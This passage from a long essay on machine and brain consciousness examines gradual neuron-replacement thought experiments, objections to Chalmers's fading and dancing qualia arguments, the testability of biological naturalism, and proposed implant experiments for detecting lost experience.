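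Seth concludes that AI running on conventional digital hardware is unlikely to become conscious, however intelligent it gets, and that consciousness becomes more plausible as machines become more like brains or living things. On the version of biological naturalism he favours, a conscious AI would have to be alive in some relevant sense. He thinks nobody should try to build one, because it might suffer, and he expects AI that merely seems conscious to arrive anyway. Block told Carroll that we can judge whether a machine is conscious only by extrapolating from ourselves, from either our brains' computations or the mechanisms beneath them. He gives each basis a 50% chance of being right. If an AI expressed a first-person point of view without having learned from text that contained one, he would find that more convincing than anything we have now.

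### Two claims and the results that would count against them

Klatzmann and Doerig distinguish two versions of biological naturalism. The first holds that non-biological parts cannot do what neurons do, and the second that they could, but without experience. Eric Schwitzgebel makes a similar distinction in *Do Computers Have the Wrong "Substrate" for Consciousness?*, though he asks only whether a machine could match an animal's behaviour and the broad outline of its mental abilities. He reads Godfrey-Smith as holding the first view and Searle the second, and thinks Block explores both.

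Schwitzgebel finds neither view compelling. If simple animals such as frogs are conscious, defenders of the first view would have to say that no ordinary computer could ever match what a frog can do, and he sees no argument for such a limit. He objects to the second view by imagining intelligent aliens that evolved from different materials on many planets. It would be odd if only creatures made like us were conscious, and once we allow some other materials, we need a reason to exclude silicon. The second view also makes consciousness less important than we might expect, because two creatures could learn, talk and plan equally well even though only one had any experience.

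A prosthesis could provide evidence against the first claim by doing everything that the living tissue it replaced did. If a device with no living parts replaced part of a person's visual cortex, the neurons it signalled to would have to respond as they did before, within their normal variation, and the person would have to see the same details and still learn from experience. Existing devices show only that non-living parts can do some of what neurons do, such as learning a single reflex.

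If such a device failed, the cause might be poor engineering, so comparing two versions would be more informative. Suppose the first copied the usual spikes of the missing cells but ignored whether signals from the senses coincided with feedback, and the patient's sight became faint. If sight recovered with a second version that detected this coincidence electronically, the result would suggest that dendritic integration matters and show that it does not have to be biological.

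The same success would not be evidence against the second claim, which is compatible with a device doing everything the neurons did. Evidence against it would have to show that the experience itself had survived, and philosophers disagree about whether a patient's report could show this.

Klatzmann and Doerig think the problem already arises with the blind woman in the CORTIVIS trial, because someone who holds the second claim could doubt that she saw the phosphenes she reported. But her electrodes stimulated living cortex rather than replacing it, so the tissue that responded still had every feature a biological naturalist might consider essential. Even someone who holds the second claim therefore has no special reason to doubt her report.

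## Do implants support the argument from gradual neuron replacement?

No surgeon has used a device to replace the tissue that realizes an experience, so philosophers have imagined the operation. In the best-known version, scientists swap a person's neurons for silicon chips that do exactly the same jobs. Chalmers bases two arguments on this idea, "fading qualia" and "dancing qualia" ("qualia" means what experiences are like). He uses them to defend his principle that systems with the same functional organization have the same experiences.

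### Earlier versions

In 1980, Pylyshyn used gradual replacement to argue against Searle, who held that understanding a language requires the causal powers of a brain. Pylyshyn imagined chips replacing a person's brain cells one by one, each with the same inputs and outputs as the cell it replaced. The person would go on talking as before, but if Searle was right, the words would at some point stop meaning anything. Savitt and Cuda discussed similar cases in the following years, Cuda in a paper against "neural chauvinism", the view that a mind requires neurons.

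Searle took up the story in 1992 and accepted an outcome that Chalmers rejects, in which the patient's experience shrinks to nothing while their behaviour stays the same. As the chips go in, the patient goes blind and wants to say so, but hears their own voice telling the doctors, "I see a red object in front of me." Searle also suggested that the patient might slowly become paralysed. Chalmers sets this aside because a paralysed patient no longer has the functional organization they started with.

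### Fading qualia

Chalmers imagines himself at a noisy basketball game, with bright red and yellow uniforms in front of him and a headache. The argument has six steps:

1. Suppose that a silicon functional isomorph of a conscious person, called Robot, had no experience.
2. There could then be a series of systems between the person and Robot, each with one more chip in place of a neuron. All would be functional isomorphs, so all would behave alike.
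3. Somewhere along the series, experience would either disappear suddenly or fade.
4. A sudden disappearance is implausible, because a single neuron would make the difference between a rich experience and none.
5. Fading is implausible, because someone halfway along would be badly wrong about their own experience.
6. Robot is therefore probably conscious after all.

The first chip needs tiny converters that turn electrical and chemical signals from its neighbours into digital input, and turn its output back into electrical and chemical signals. Once chips have replaced two neighbouring neurons, they can exchange digital signals directly. By the end of the series, no biochemical process plays an essential part.

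Against a sudden disappearance, Chalmers argues that the laws of nature contain no such jumps, and that any particular point for it would be arbitrary. Mogensen (2025), in *How to resist the Fading Qualia Argument*, discusses a possible exception that two other philosophers, Sebastián and Martínez, have proposed. They let *H* stand for the vividness of experience and *L* for the number of active neurons, on a scale that can run below zero, and suppose that

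*rate of change of H = LH + H³ − H⁵*

Vividness stops changing where the right-hand side is zero, which happens at *H* = 0 and, when *L* is at least −0.25, also at *H²* = (1 ± √(1 + 4*L*)) ÷ 2. As *L* falls to −0.25, the stable level of vividness falls to about 0.71. Below that value of *L*, the only stable level is zero, so the loss of one more neuron can end an experience that was still fairly vivid. Mogensen objects that Sebastián and Martínez give no reason to think vividness obeys this equation. He adds that *H* would still pass through every value on its way to zero.

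Chalmers argues against fading with the case of Joe, who is halfway along the series. Joe says he sees bright red uniforms but experiences only a tepid pink, and he complains of a headache when he feels only a mild twinge. When people fall asleep, their abilities fade along with their experience, but Joe can still tell subtly different reds apart and reasons as well as ever. Chalmers thinks it very unlikely that a rational, conscious person could be so wrong about what they are experiencing.

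Some real people are as wrong about their own experience as Joe would be. Patients with Anton syndrome, who are blind because of brain damage, insist that they can see. Chalmers replies that their reasoning is impaired and Joe's is not. According to Mogensen, Block answers that something is wrong with Joe too, because the processes he uses to examine his experience are misfiring. Chalmers counts Joe as healthy because Joe has the same functional organization as a healthy person, but the dispute is about whether functional organization settles everything about a mind.

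Searle's patient knows they are going blind, so they are not mistaken in this way. Chalmers argues that nothing in the brain could hold that knowledge. The remaining neurons are doing just what they did when the patient believed they could see, and Searle would not say that the chips hold the new belief.

### Dancing qualia

Even if Robot must be conscious, it might see blue where the person sees red. The systems between them could then see intermediate colours without being wrong about how vivid or varied their experience was. Chalmers needs another argument to rule this out.

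Chalmers compares the systems with 10% of the brain replaced, 20%, and so on. Red and blue are too different for ten unnoticeable steps to connect them, so at least two neighbouring systems must have noticeably different experiences, though they differ physically in only a tenth of the brain. He imagines building that tenth in silicon and installing it in a person's head as a backup, with a switch that puts either the neurons or the chips in control.

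The person looks at an apple while someone flips the switch back and forth. If the material matters to experience, the person's experience of the apple changes from red to blue and back again. But their functional organization is the same in both positions, so they cannot be startled, remark on the change or even be distracted by it. Chalmers considers it extremely implausible that someone paying full attention could miss the change. In 1995 he thought the switch made a stronger case than the gradual series, but Mogensen reports that Chalmers has since reversed that judgement.

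Chalmers also notes that the molecules in everyone's neurons change constantly. If experience depended on such molecular details, it might be changing all the time without anyone noticing. A biological naturalist can answer that the features thought to matter, such as metabolism, survive this turnover, whereas replacing neurons with chips would remove them.

Chalmers admits that the switch cannot rule out a change too slight to notice, or one in something the person is not attending to. He also admits that it works only for a small part of the brain, because replacing half the brain might create a new person, who would have no earlier experience to compare with the current one.

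Chalmers presents both arguments as evidence that his conclusion is plausible, not as proof. He grants that fading and dancing qualia are logically possible and claims only that they are unlikely in the actual world. Both arguments also assume a perfect functional copy, one disposed to behave as the original would in every circumstance.

### Whose reports can be trusted?

Schwitzgebel also suspects that other materials could support experience, because of his argument about aliens, but he thinks the replacement argument fails. In *An Objection to Chalmers's Fading Qualia Argument* (2024), he argues that it will not convince its intended audience, people who doubt that silicon can support experience. They will not believe Robot when it says it has vivid experiences, and if they did, they would not need the argument.

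These people have no obvious reason to believe Joe either. The systems just before Robot in the series are almost identical to it, and nothing marks the point at which a doubter should start to trust what they say. The doubter could extend trust from the normal person along the series, or extend distrust back from Robot. Chalmers appeals to the general reliability of human introspection, but Joe is not a normal human case.

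A 2022 post of the same title, which Schwitzgebel adapted from a paper with David Billy Udell, extends the point to people who think introspection can never be wrong. They can say that Robot's reports come from a process that only resembles introspection. But they then have to ask whether Joe is introspecting, and Chalmers gives them no way to tell.

Schwitzgebel also explains why Joe's mistake would be unsurprising. Suppose that one part of the brain monitors the others and checks the visual areas for an experience of red. If chips have replaced the visual areas, they send back exactly the signal that the neurons would have sent, so Joe will conclude that he is seeing red whether or not he is. Similarly, someone with excellent eyesight would call a red tree green if a device in front of the tree turned its red light into green light.

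Schwitzgebel calls this a cartoon of introspection, but the difficulty arises for any process that learns about an experience through signals from the replaced tissue. The switch has the same problem, since the monitoring part receives the same signals whichever way it is set. If the switch replaced the monitoring part too, the person would have no memory or concept with which to notice the difference. This may already happen on a small scale when someone blinks and does not notice that a shade of maroon now looks slightly different.

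Supporters of Chalmers can still point out how large Joe's error is. Schwitzgebel agrees with Block that familiar cases provide no precedent for introspection failing so massively. But no familiar case involves a silicon visual cortex either, so the lack of precedent is weak evidence about what would happen with one. Schwitzgebel also accepts that treating the person, Joe and Robot alike is simpler. Doubters suspect that nature is not simple in this respect, and the thought experiment gives them no independent reason to drop that suspicion.

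### Vagueness and the whole brain

Removing grains from a heap of sand one at a time eventually leaves no heap, though no single grain seems to make the difference. Some critics say the fading argument relies on this puzzle. Chalmers replies that he allows for a gradual loss of consciousness, but objects to it because Joe would be massively mistaken about his own experience. Mogensen thinks vagueness causes a different problem for the argument.

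He asks us to suppose that an experience is a certain pattern of brain activity, much as water is H₂O. Swapping neurons for chips preserves the pattern but makes it less and less clear that the activity is *brain* activity. He compares this with gradually replacing the metal in a bronze statue of Aristotle with gold. At some stage there is no fact about whether the statue is still a bronze of Aristotle, but it is never a bronze of anyone else.

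On this view, there is no fact about whether Joe, in the middle of the series, has the vivid experience of the game. He definitely has no other experience, such as a tepid pink one, so his experience has not faded as Chalmers imagines, and he is not a conscious person who is wrong about what he sees. Experience also does not vanish suddenly, because no single replacement takes someone from definitely having the vivid experience to definitely lacking it.

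Some philosophers think that even vague words have exact boundaries, which nobody can know. They would have to say that replacing one particular neuron ends the experience. Mogensen argues that this is less strange than it sounds. If someone writes "Teru is wearing brightly colored yellow socks" again and again, pressing more lightly each time, the writing grows fainter but the socks it describes stay bright yellow. At some point no sentence is left. The physical process underlying an experience might likewise degrade without making the experienced colours any duller.

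Mogensen's main reply depends on two disputed assumptions. The first is that consciousness can have borderline cases, which Chalmers and others find hard to believe. Mogensen answers that a sharp first moment of consciousness is also hard to believe, because life developed gradually from single cells to humans. The second assumption is that the parts of a conscious pattern are conscious only because they belong to the whole.

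Mogensen needs this holism because scientists might replace all the visual neurons first. Without holism, one would expect Joe to lose only his visual experience and not know it, which is the kind of error Chalmers finds implausible. Under holism, Joe has the entire original experience or none of it, or there is no fact about which. In a 2024 working paper version, Mogensen says he is confident that consciousness has vague boundaries but goes "back and forth" on whether to believe the holism. He claims to have exposed weaknesses in the replacement argument without refuting it.

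Chalmers's argument would still face a problem if holism were rejected. Lamme thinks that activity within the visual areas can realize a visual experience by itself, and such activity might never reach the areas that people use to judge their experiences. Mogensen notes that people could then be wrong about an experience even though their brains were working normally.

On Mogensen's holism, if a chip took over a small part of someone's visual cortex, the overall pattern would still count as brain activity, so the person would keep the whole experience, including sight. Someone who thinks that experience needs a brain could therefore expect the first such device, and many after it, to succeed. The earlier estimate that a successful prosthesis in tissue very likely to be part of the realizer would multiply the odds by ten leaves out this version of substrate dependence. Evidence against this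 version would have to come from a mostly artificial brain.

### Changing experience and experiencing change

Van Heuveln, Dietrich and Oshima (1998) argue in *Let's Dance!* that Chalmers's switch argument confuses a change of experience with an experience of change. They call the person CarboBob when the neurons are in control and SiliBob when the chips are. If CarboBob sees an apple as red and SiliBob sees it as blue, it does not follow that either of them experiences the apple changing colour.

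To notice a change, SiliBob would have to compare the blue apple with a memory of the red one. Van Heuveln and colleagues suggest that people remember what something looked like by reusing some of the machinery they saw it with. SiliBob's machinery produces blue, so he would remember the apple as blue and notice no change. The same is true if the switch replaces the whole brain at once. The new silicon brain would be physically the same whether or not a living brain had come before it, so it could hold no trace of a difference between the two.

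van Heuveln and colleagues take no side on whether material matters. Their reply also has a cost if Bob is one person throughout, because he then remembers a blue apple when he saw a red one a moment ago. Chalmers could say that this false memory is as implausible as the unnoticed change. They warn against trying to settle whether Bob is one person or two, because the answer depends on whether one identifies people by their material or their organization.

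Their objection also leaves the gradual series untouched. Joe is wrong about what he is experiencing now, whatever he remembers.

### If neurons have no perfect copy

Perhaps no chip could do exactly what a neuron does, because of how neurons work or because a chip could not exchange the right signals with its living neighbours. Mogensen cites Cao on how difficult it is to get chips and neurons to interact without altering the brain's functional organization. If such chips are impossible, Joe and Robot could never exist.

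Chalmers replies that his principle would be unaffected if silicon could not match the organization of a brain, because it concerns only systems that share a functional organization. He also expects that gradual replacement would be possible between some other pairs of systems, and thinks it would be arbitrary for the principle to hold only for those.

That protects the principle but limits what follows from it. If only living neurons could ever have the organization of a brain, experience like ours would need living neurons in practice, even if organization alone determined it. Godfrey-Smith would expect a close but imperfect copy to function somewhat differently. Chalmers's arguments do not cover such a copy, and every prosthesis so far has been imperfect.

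### Switching an implant off

People notice when their implants are switched off. Phosphenes from Dobelle's electrodes vanished as soon as the current stopped, and when a cochlear implant user takes off the processor, the sound it was providing stops. These reactions resemble the ones Chalmers says a person could not have in his thought experiment. But switching off an implant changes the signals that the rest of the brain receives, and the switch in his thought experiment does not.

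| Case | What changes | Signals reaching the rest of the brain | What the person notices |
|---|---|---|---|
| Chalmers's switch | Chips take over from neurons | The same | Nothing, by design |
| Turning an implant off | The device stops firing neurons | Missing | The sensation stops |
| Changing an implant's settings | The pattern of current | Different | Often a different sensation |
| Listening with an implanted ear, then a normal one | Hair cells instead of electrodes | Different | Usually a different sound |

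Chalmers's principle that people notice large changes in their experience fits the last three cases. But everyone in the dispute, including Schwitzgebel, accepts the principle in such cases, because introspection receives a signal that something has changed. They disagree about changes that send no such signal, and an implant cannot produce such a change by turning on or off.

Suppose that a future cochlear implant made every fibre of the auditory nerve fire just as the hair cells would have done, and that someone with working hair cells could alternate between the two without hearing any difference. This would be a real version of Chalmers's switch, but it would not test substrate dependence. Hair cells are upstream causes of hearing, so a supporter of substrate dependence would also predict no difference. To test the claim, the switch would have to replace tissue that realizes the experience.

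### The missing first step

Cortical implants act on tissue that may be part of the physical basis of experience, but they change its activity and leave its material the same. The thought experiment requires replacing the material while preserving the activity.

The lobster's electronic neuron and the hippocampal device only roughly copied what they stood in for. The silicon circuits from Bath reproduced a neuron's behaviour more closely, but nobody has put one in a brain in place of a cell. No existing case replaces tissue that realizes an experience with a different material while keeping the tissue's function the same.

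Even if engineers could replace one neuron with a chip, they would learn little about experience. Single neurons rarely make a noticeable difference, so both sides would expect the person to feel the same. The dispute concerns the middle and end of the series, when chips have replaced many neurons. A real series would also take time, during which the remaining neurons might adapt to imperfect chips and hide the effect of the replacements.

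Implants support a more modest claim, that living neurons can work with artificial signals. In 1995, Chalmers pointed to prosthetic arms and legs, expected prosthetic eyes in the foreseeable future, and saw no reason in principle why a prosthetic neuron should be impossible. Retinal implants have since given some blind people a limited form of sight. Neurons can pass on even a crude artificial signal, and the rest of the brain can use it. The two-way interface in Pittsburgh also read spikes from living neurons and sent current to others.

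Chalmers's chips would need to do both at every connection. This evidence makes a mixed system of neurons and electronics more plausible, but it does little to answer Cao's worry about exact copies, because today's electrodes usually fire many cells together and do not release transmitter onto chosen synapses as a neuron does.

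## Could an experiment detect experience lost through replacement?

Suppose a chip replaces a small part of someone's visual cortex, and a doctor asks what the person sees. If the chip does everything the missing neurons did, the rest of the brain receives the same signals as before, so the person gives the same answers even if some experience has been lost. If the chip does only part of the neurons' work, the person may say that their sight has faded. But the missing work could explain this, and a better chip made of the same material might restore their sight. The person's report doesn't show whether the material mattered in either case.

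This dilemma reduces the value of a successful prosthesis as evidence. The earlier formula for the odds in favour of substrate independence assumed that researchers could observe whether the experience survived. In practice they observe only what the patient says and does, so they also need *r*, the probability that the patient would report a loss if there was one. With *q* again the probability that the replaced tissue belongs to the realizer, a patient who reports no loss changes the odds as follows:

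*new odds = old odds × 1 / (1 − qr)*

With *q* at 0.9, the odds rise by a factor of 10 if patients always report a loss (*r* = 1), but only by a factor of 1.8 if they report it half the time. If a perfect chip keeps patients from ever reporting a loss, *r* is zero and the odds stay the same. Much of the disagreement about the proposed experiments is about the value of *r*.

### Klatzmann and Doerig's argument

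Klatzmann and Doerig use the dilemma against what they call Type A biological naturalism, the version on which a machine could process information exactly as a brain does and still lack experience. They illustrate it with an AND gate, a device that gives an output only when both its inputs are on. An AND gate made of electrical parts and one made of water pipes do the same computation with different physics. A Type A theorist thinks such physical differences can decide whether a system has any experience.

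Klatzmann and Doerig argue that every test of consciousness ultimately relies on behaviour. Researchers study what people experience by presenting a stimulus and asking for a report, and they study whether someone is conscious at all by looking for outward signs. Suppose a chip replaces a part of a patient's brain that is crucial for consciousness. The Type A theorist assumes that the chip can process information just as the neurons did, so the patient would still insist on being conscious and behave the same in every experiment. The theorist may still say that the patient's experience has changed or gone, but no result could support this.

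They apply the same doubt to the blind woman in the CORTIVIS trial, but living cortex responded to her implant, so the argument fits a future chip better. They accept that Type A could be true but call it "scientifically inert".

Klatzmann and Doerig consider the other version, Type B, testable. Its defenders think that only biology can do the necessary processing, so they can name a feature, say what it lets neurons do, and predict that experience comes and goes with that feature. Klatzmann and Doerig apply this to self-production. Defenders who say which abilities self-production gives a system, and how those abilities affect experience, have a hypothesis, but if they say that self-production is enough for experience whatever it does, they have returned to Type A.

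The argument also limits what a functionalist can learn from a perfect chip. Functionalists and Type A theorists both predict that the patient's reports will not change, so unchanged reports are not evidence of whether experience has stayed or gone. Klatzmann and Doerig could answer that people normally accept one another's reports, so anyone who doubts them needs a reason. That rule is fair between two people with similar brains, but a Type A theorist can doubt the patient's reports because the patient's brain is no longer similar.

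### The unfolding argument

Klatzmann and Doerig model their reasoning on the unfolding argument, which Doerig and others published in 2019 against integrated information theory. The theory ties consciousness to a quantity called Φ ("phi"), which measures how far a system's parts affect one another as a whole. A system in which signals travel only forwards has a Φ of zero.

A small example shows how to remove feedback without changing behaviour. Imagine a unit that keeps track of whether it has received an odd or even number of flashes. At each moment it combines its last state with the new input:

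*s(t) = s(t − 1) ⊕ x(t)*

Here *x* is 1 for a flash and 0 for none, and ⊕ gives 1 if exactly one of the two values is 1. The unit's state feeds back into itself. To unfold it, we build a separate unit for each moment, so that *s₁ = x₁*, *s₂ = s₁ ⊕ x₂* and *s₃ = s₂ ⊕ x₃*. If the inputs are flash, nothing, flash, both versions give 1, 1, 0. In the unfolded version, each unit works once and no signal returns to an earlier unit. Longer runs need more units, but both versions give the same answers until the units run out.

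*Formalizing Falsification for Theories of Consciousness Across Computational Hierarchies* (2020) states that for any conscious system with feedback and a Φ above zero, a strictly feed-forward system with a Φ of zero can reproduce the input–output behaviour perfectly. Both systems would therefore give the same answer if asked whether they are conscious. Integrated information theory counts only the first as conscious, and no experiment that relies on their answers could show that the theory is right. Klatzmann and Doerig's chip patient raises the same difficulty, except that the disputed feature is living tissue rather than feedback.

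The unfolding argument may also be a problem for functionalists. Unfolding keeps a system's inputs and outputs but changes the causal relations among its parts, and Chalmers's principle depends on those relations. If untestability counts against a theory that gives feedback a special role, it seems to count against his principle too, unless input–output behaviour is all that matters to experience, which few people on either side believe.

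### Evidence other than reports

A defender of substrate dependence can reply that researchers have other evidence. Klatzmann and Doerig themselves mention the bispectral index. They class it as a behavioural indicator, but a monitor computes it from electrical recordings taken at the scalp. Doctors did, however, learn what its values mean by comparing them with how patients respond.

Researchers also study brains that cannot report anything. An article in Scientific American describes hemispherotomy, an operation for severe epilepsy that disconnects half of the brain from the other half and from the outside world but preserves its blood supply. Recent studies suggest that the networks in the isolated half remain surprisingly intact, and some researchers ask whether it could be an "island of awareness".

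Methods that infer experience from brain activity are useful when the tissue is alive, but they would not help with a perfect chip. A program trained to recognize the activity that goes with seeing would find the same pattern in the chip, because the chip copies it. A scan that measures oxygen use would show a difference, but only because the chip is made of different material, which we already knew.

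Another reply is that a claim can be true even if nobody can test it, as Klatzmann and Doerig grant. This is relevant to someone deciding whether to accept a chip, because losing experience would matter just as much if nobody could detect the loss. But the reply gives that person no reason to think the claim is true.

Supporters of integrated information theory give a more promising reply: we should judge a theory by how well it explains the cases we already accept. *Only what exists can cause* (2022) proposes to assess the theory by whether it predicts the presence and content of consciousness in our own experience and brains. *Evaluating Artificial Consciousness through Integrated Information Theory* (2025) adds that confidence in the theory's conclusions about machines should depend on how well it has done in humans.

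The dispute about substrates is hard to settle because biology and organization go together in every human brain. An anaesthetic that stops the upper dendrites from influencing the cell body changes both a biological process and what the cell computes. Its effect fits the theory that dendritic integration matters and also the theory that it matters only in living cells. One theory might still be better because it explains more or assumes less, and what it implies about chips would then carry some weight. Integrated information theory would not support biological naturalism, because it allows for consciousness in any material with the right causal powers.

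### Schneider's chip test

The philosopher Susan Schneider thinks people could find out by trying brain chips themselves. Schneider (2016) imagines a patient in 2045 who stays awake while surgeons replace a part of the brain responsible for some aspect of consciousness with a chip. The patient checks whether any experience is missing, such as part of the visual field. In *Susan Schneider's Proposed Tests for AI Consciousness*, Udell and Schwitzgebel (2020) describe a reversible version, in which doctors temporarily suppress activity in one brain region and a chip takes over its function while the person introspects.

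Schneider wants the test partly to learn about artificial intelligence. If the patient loses no experience, she concludes that the chip's material can support experience in the right setting. This would not show that a machine with such chips is conscious, since the machine might have the wrong organization. The result would also apply only to machines with chips of the same kind and design.

If the patient loses something, the cause may be an unsuitable material or a badly made chip. Schneider and Mandik, in *How Philosophy of Mind can Shape the Future*, call this a "substitution failure". They think that many years of failed attempts would be some evidence against silicon, though never conclusive. A reader commenting on Schneider's post raised another possibility, which Schwitzgebel accepted. The chip might support an experience that is separate from the patient's own, much as a piece surgically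 removed from a friend's brain might. The patient would then notice a gap even though the material was suitable.

Udell and Schwitzgebel mainly object, as Schwitzgebel does to Chalmers, that doubters have little reason to trust a partly silicon person's report. Schneider and Mandik have a possible answer. They doubt that a silicon part would ever be a perfect copy, and they expect that a part that failed to support experience would signal to other brain areas that something was wrong, as brain damage does. In other words, they expect *r* to be high.

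It is hard to see why the sign should appear, though. A chip that processed visual signals well would send on good signals whether or not it supported experience. If lacking experience changed what the chip sent, the chip would be falling short in function, which is a Type B failure. Schneider and Mandik also mention people who deny their blindness as an example of how a loss would show. Those patients do not notice the loss, but other people do because the patients bump into things. A patient with a good chip would not bump into things.

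Schneider considers a "sham qualia chip", which would make patients believe they have an experience they lack. She thinks building one would take deliberate extra effort, so the public would probably know. Schwitzgebel doubts that a sham chip would be harder to build than a real one. Engineers could also build one without intending to. If they kept adjusting a chip until patients stopped complaining, they would be selecting for reassuring reports, which a sham chip would produce just as well as a real one.

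Udell and Schwitzgebel still see a use for the test. Replacing a whole brain at once might produce something that behaves like the original person but relies heavily on feed-forward processing, and that reliance would be hard to detect from outside. Gradual replacement might expose it, because each new part has to exchange signals with the living neurons around it. A supporter of integrated information theory could use the test to check how the replacement is organized, without taking the subject's reports as proof of experience.

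### Watanabe's artificial hemisphere

The neuroscientist Masataka Watanabe proposes replacing half of the cortex at once. He builds on Roger Sperry's studies of "split-brain" patients, whose surgeons had cut the corpus callosum, the main bundle of fibres between the brain's hemispheres. The studies suggested that each hemisphere then had its own stream of consciousness. Each hemisphere serves the opposite half of the visual field, so a person with a living left hemisphere and an artificial right one would rely on the device for everything to the left of their gaze.

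The device would be a computer simulation of spiking neurons. Watanabe would copy its wiring from the brain of someone who had died, then train it, for example on a lifetime's worth of video. To connect it, surgeons would cut the three fibre bundles that link the hemispheres and insert a flat array of electrodes, coated with tissue onto which the cut fibres could regrow. Research Features' *Rethinking our consciousness* describes the work as still theoretical, although Watanabe thinks the hardware might be ready in a decade or so if all goes well.

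The person would then check whether the two halves of the visual field appeared unified, according to OIST's lecture announcement *Career Exploration* (2020). If they did, Watanabe would conclude that the device was conscious. On his University of Tokyo page, he argues that no outside measurement could establish this, so we must connect a machine to our own brains and see for ourselves.

The conclusion depends on what he calls a "master-master" arrangement, in which each hemisphere produces the experience of its own half of the visual field. If the living hemisphere could produce the whole picture using data from the device, a unified view would show only that the device supplied accurate visual data. His starting point is also disputed. Neuroskeptic (2017), in *Split Brain, Undivided Consciousness?*, reports on a paper arguing that split-brain patients have divided perception but a single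 consciousness.

A deeper problem is that the living left hemisphere controls speech in most people, and the device can affect it only through the fibres. Watanabe (2014), in *Turing Test for Machine Consciousness and the Chaotic Spatiotemporal Fluctuation Hypothesis*, claims that a conscious device would let the person see a difference between two objects even if the signals through the fibres were the same for both. He admits that this would violate the known laws of physics, but thinks it probably already happens in ordinary brains through chaotic fluctuations in neural activity.

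The person can tell the experimenter which object it is only if information about the difference has reached the living hemisphere. That hemisphere could then have produced the answer whether or not the device was conscious. Seeing for oneself therefore doesn't escape the dilemma, at least for anyone who relies on what the person says. A failed test would also be hard to interpret, because the wiring, training, link or material could be at fault.

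Watanabe also suggests a smaller test in animals. Researchers would cut the connections between two living hemispheres and replace them with an artificial link that can filter out the fluctuations. If the animal could match objects on its left and right with the full link but not with the filtered one, he would count that as strong support for his theory about fluctuations. The experiment would not test substrate dependence, since both hemispheres would be alive. Filtering might also remove ordinary information the animal needs for the task.

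### Blindsight

Some people with damage to the primary visual cortex say they have no visual experience in part of their visual field, but when researchers make them guess, they can often point to a light there or tell which way it moved. This condition, called blindsight, is unrelated to Neuralink's Blindsight implant, which aims to give blind people visual experiences.

Blindsight shows that good performance on a visual task does not prove that someone sees. A person with a visual prosthesis might identify shapes correctly because its signals reach the brain systems that control guessing or pointing, and still see nothing. To find this out, researchers would have to ask what the person experienced as well as score the answers.

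Blindsight does not prove that information processing and awareness are completely separate, although Neuroscience News presents it as proof. People with blindsight discriminate visual stimuli much less well than people with normal sight, so they do not have the same function without the experience. Some may have a faint experience that they don't want to call seeing. The stroke patient SL, for example, reported sensing that something had appeared. A functionalist can also explain the condition, because the damage cuts off signals that the rest of the brain needs to report seeing.

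The same article describes a warning from Hakwan Lau's team about experiments on awareness. Making a picture hard to see also reduces how much information the brain can process about it, so a difference that researchers attribute to awareness may come from the lost information. Researchers testing a prosthesis should therefore compare conditions in which people perform equally well.

### Varying one feature at a time

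Klatzmann and Doerig ask for experiments in which a biological feature is present in one condition and absent in another. A prosthesis would suit this because engineers could add or remove a feature without changing the rest of the device. Nobody has run such an experiment.

The participants would be people who had already lost a small patch of visual cortex on one side, for instance through a stroke, so nobody would have to give up healthy tissue. They would have a blind patch in one half of the visual field, and the matching place in the other half would serve as the comparison. The device would record from surviving cells that used to feed the damaged patch, calculate what the patch would have sent on, and stimulate the cells that used to receive it. The experiment would then have five steps:

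1. Engineers fit the device to recordings of natural activity in healthy cortex. They never adjust it to make the patient report more, which would risk producing a sham chip.
2. They prepare versions that differ in one feature. A basic version copies only the usual rates of firing. Others add natural spike timing, detection of sensory input that coincides with feedback, or a response to changing acetylcholine levels.
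3. A computer switches between versions at random within a session, so the brain has little time to adapt. Neither the patient nor the experimenter knows which version is running, and some trials have no stimulation.
4. The researchers show patterns on both sides and make those on the healthy side fainter until the patient identifies them equally well on each.
5. The patient says whether they saw each pattern and matches its appearance on one side to its appearance on the other.

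Suppose, using invented numbers, that the patient identifies 80% of patterns correctly on both sides. With the basic version, they report seeing 30% of the patterns on the device's side and 75% on the healthy side. Adding coincidence detection raises the figure on the device's side to 70%. A result like this would suggest that coincidence detection contributes to reported sight beyond its effect on accuracy, and that electronics can supply it. The table gives the main possibilities.

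| Accuracy on the device's side | Reported sight there | What it would suggest |
|---|---|---|
| Good | Like the healthy side | The experience survived, if the report is right |
| Good | Faint or missing | The device lacks something needed for the experience or for reporting it |
| Near chance | Faint or missing | The device does too little to test the material |
| Near chance | Like the healthy side | The patient may be wrong, as in Anton syndrome |

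The second row is the most informative, because a later version can show which feature was missing. If no electronic version restored the reported sight but a graft of living neurons did, that would favour Type B. A Type A theorist could accept every result and still doubt a report that matched the healthy side. The experiment would also provide little evidence about metabolism, because engineers cannot yet build electronics that rebuild their own parts.

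The choice of region involves a compromise. The primary visual cortex in each hemisphere maps one half of the visual field, so the healthy side is easy to use as a comparison, but this region may only send signals to the neurons that produce the experience. Later areas are more likely to belong to the realizer, but many of their cells respond to both halves of the field. Damage there also tends to impair a particular ability, such as recognizing faces, instead of leaving a blind patch.

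The device would also be hard to build because, unlike today's implants, it would have to activate chosen cells with natural timing and record their responses. Researchers would probably begin with monkeys, which can learn to signal that nothing appeared, a rough substitute for asking them whether they saw a pattern.
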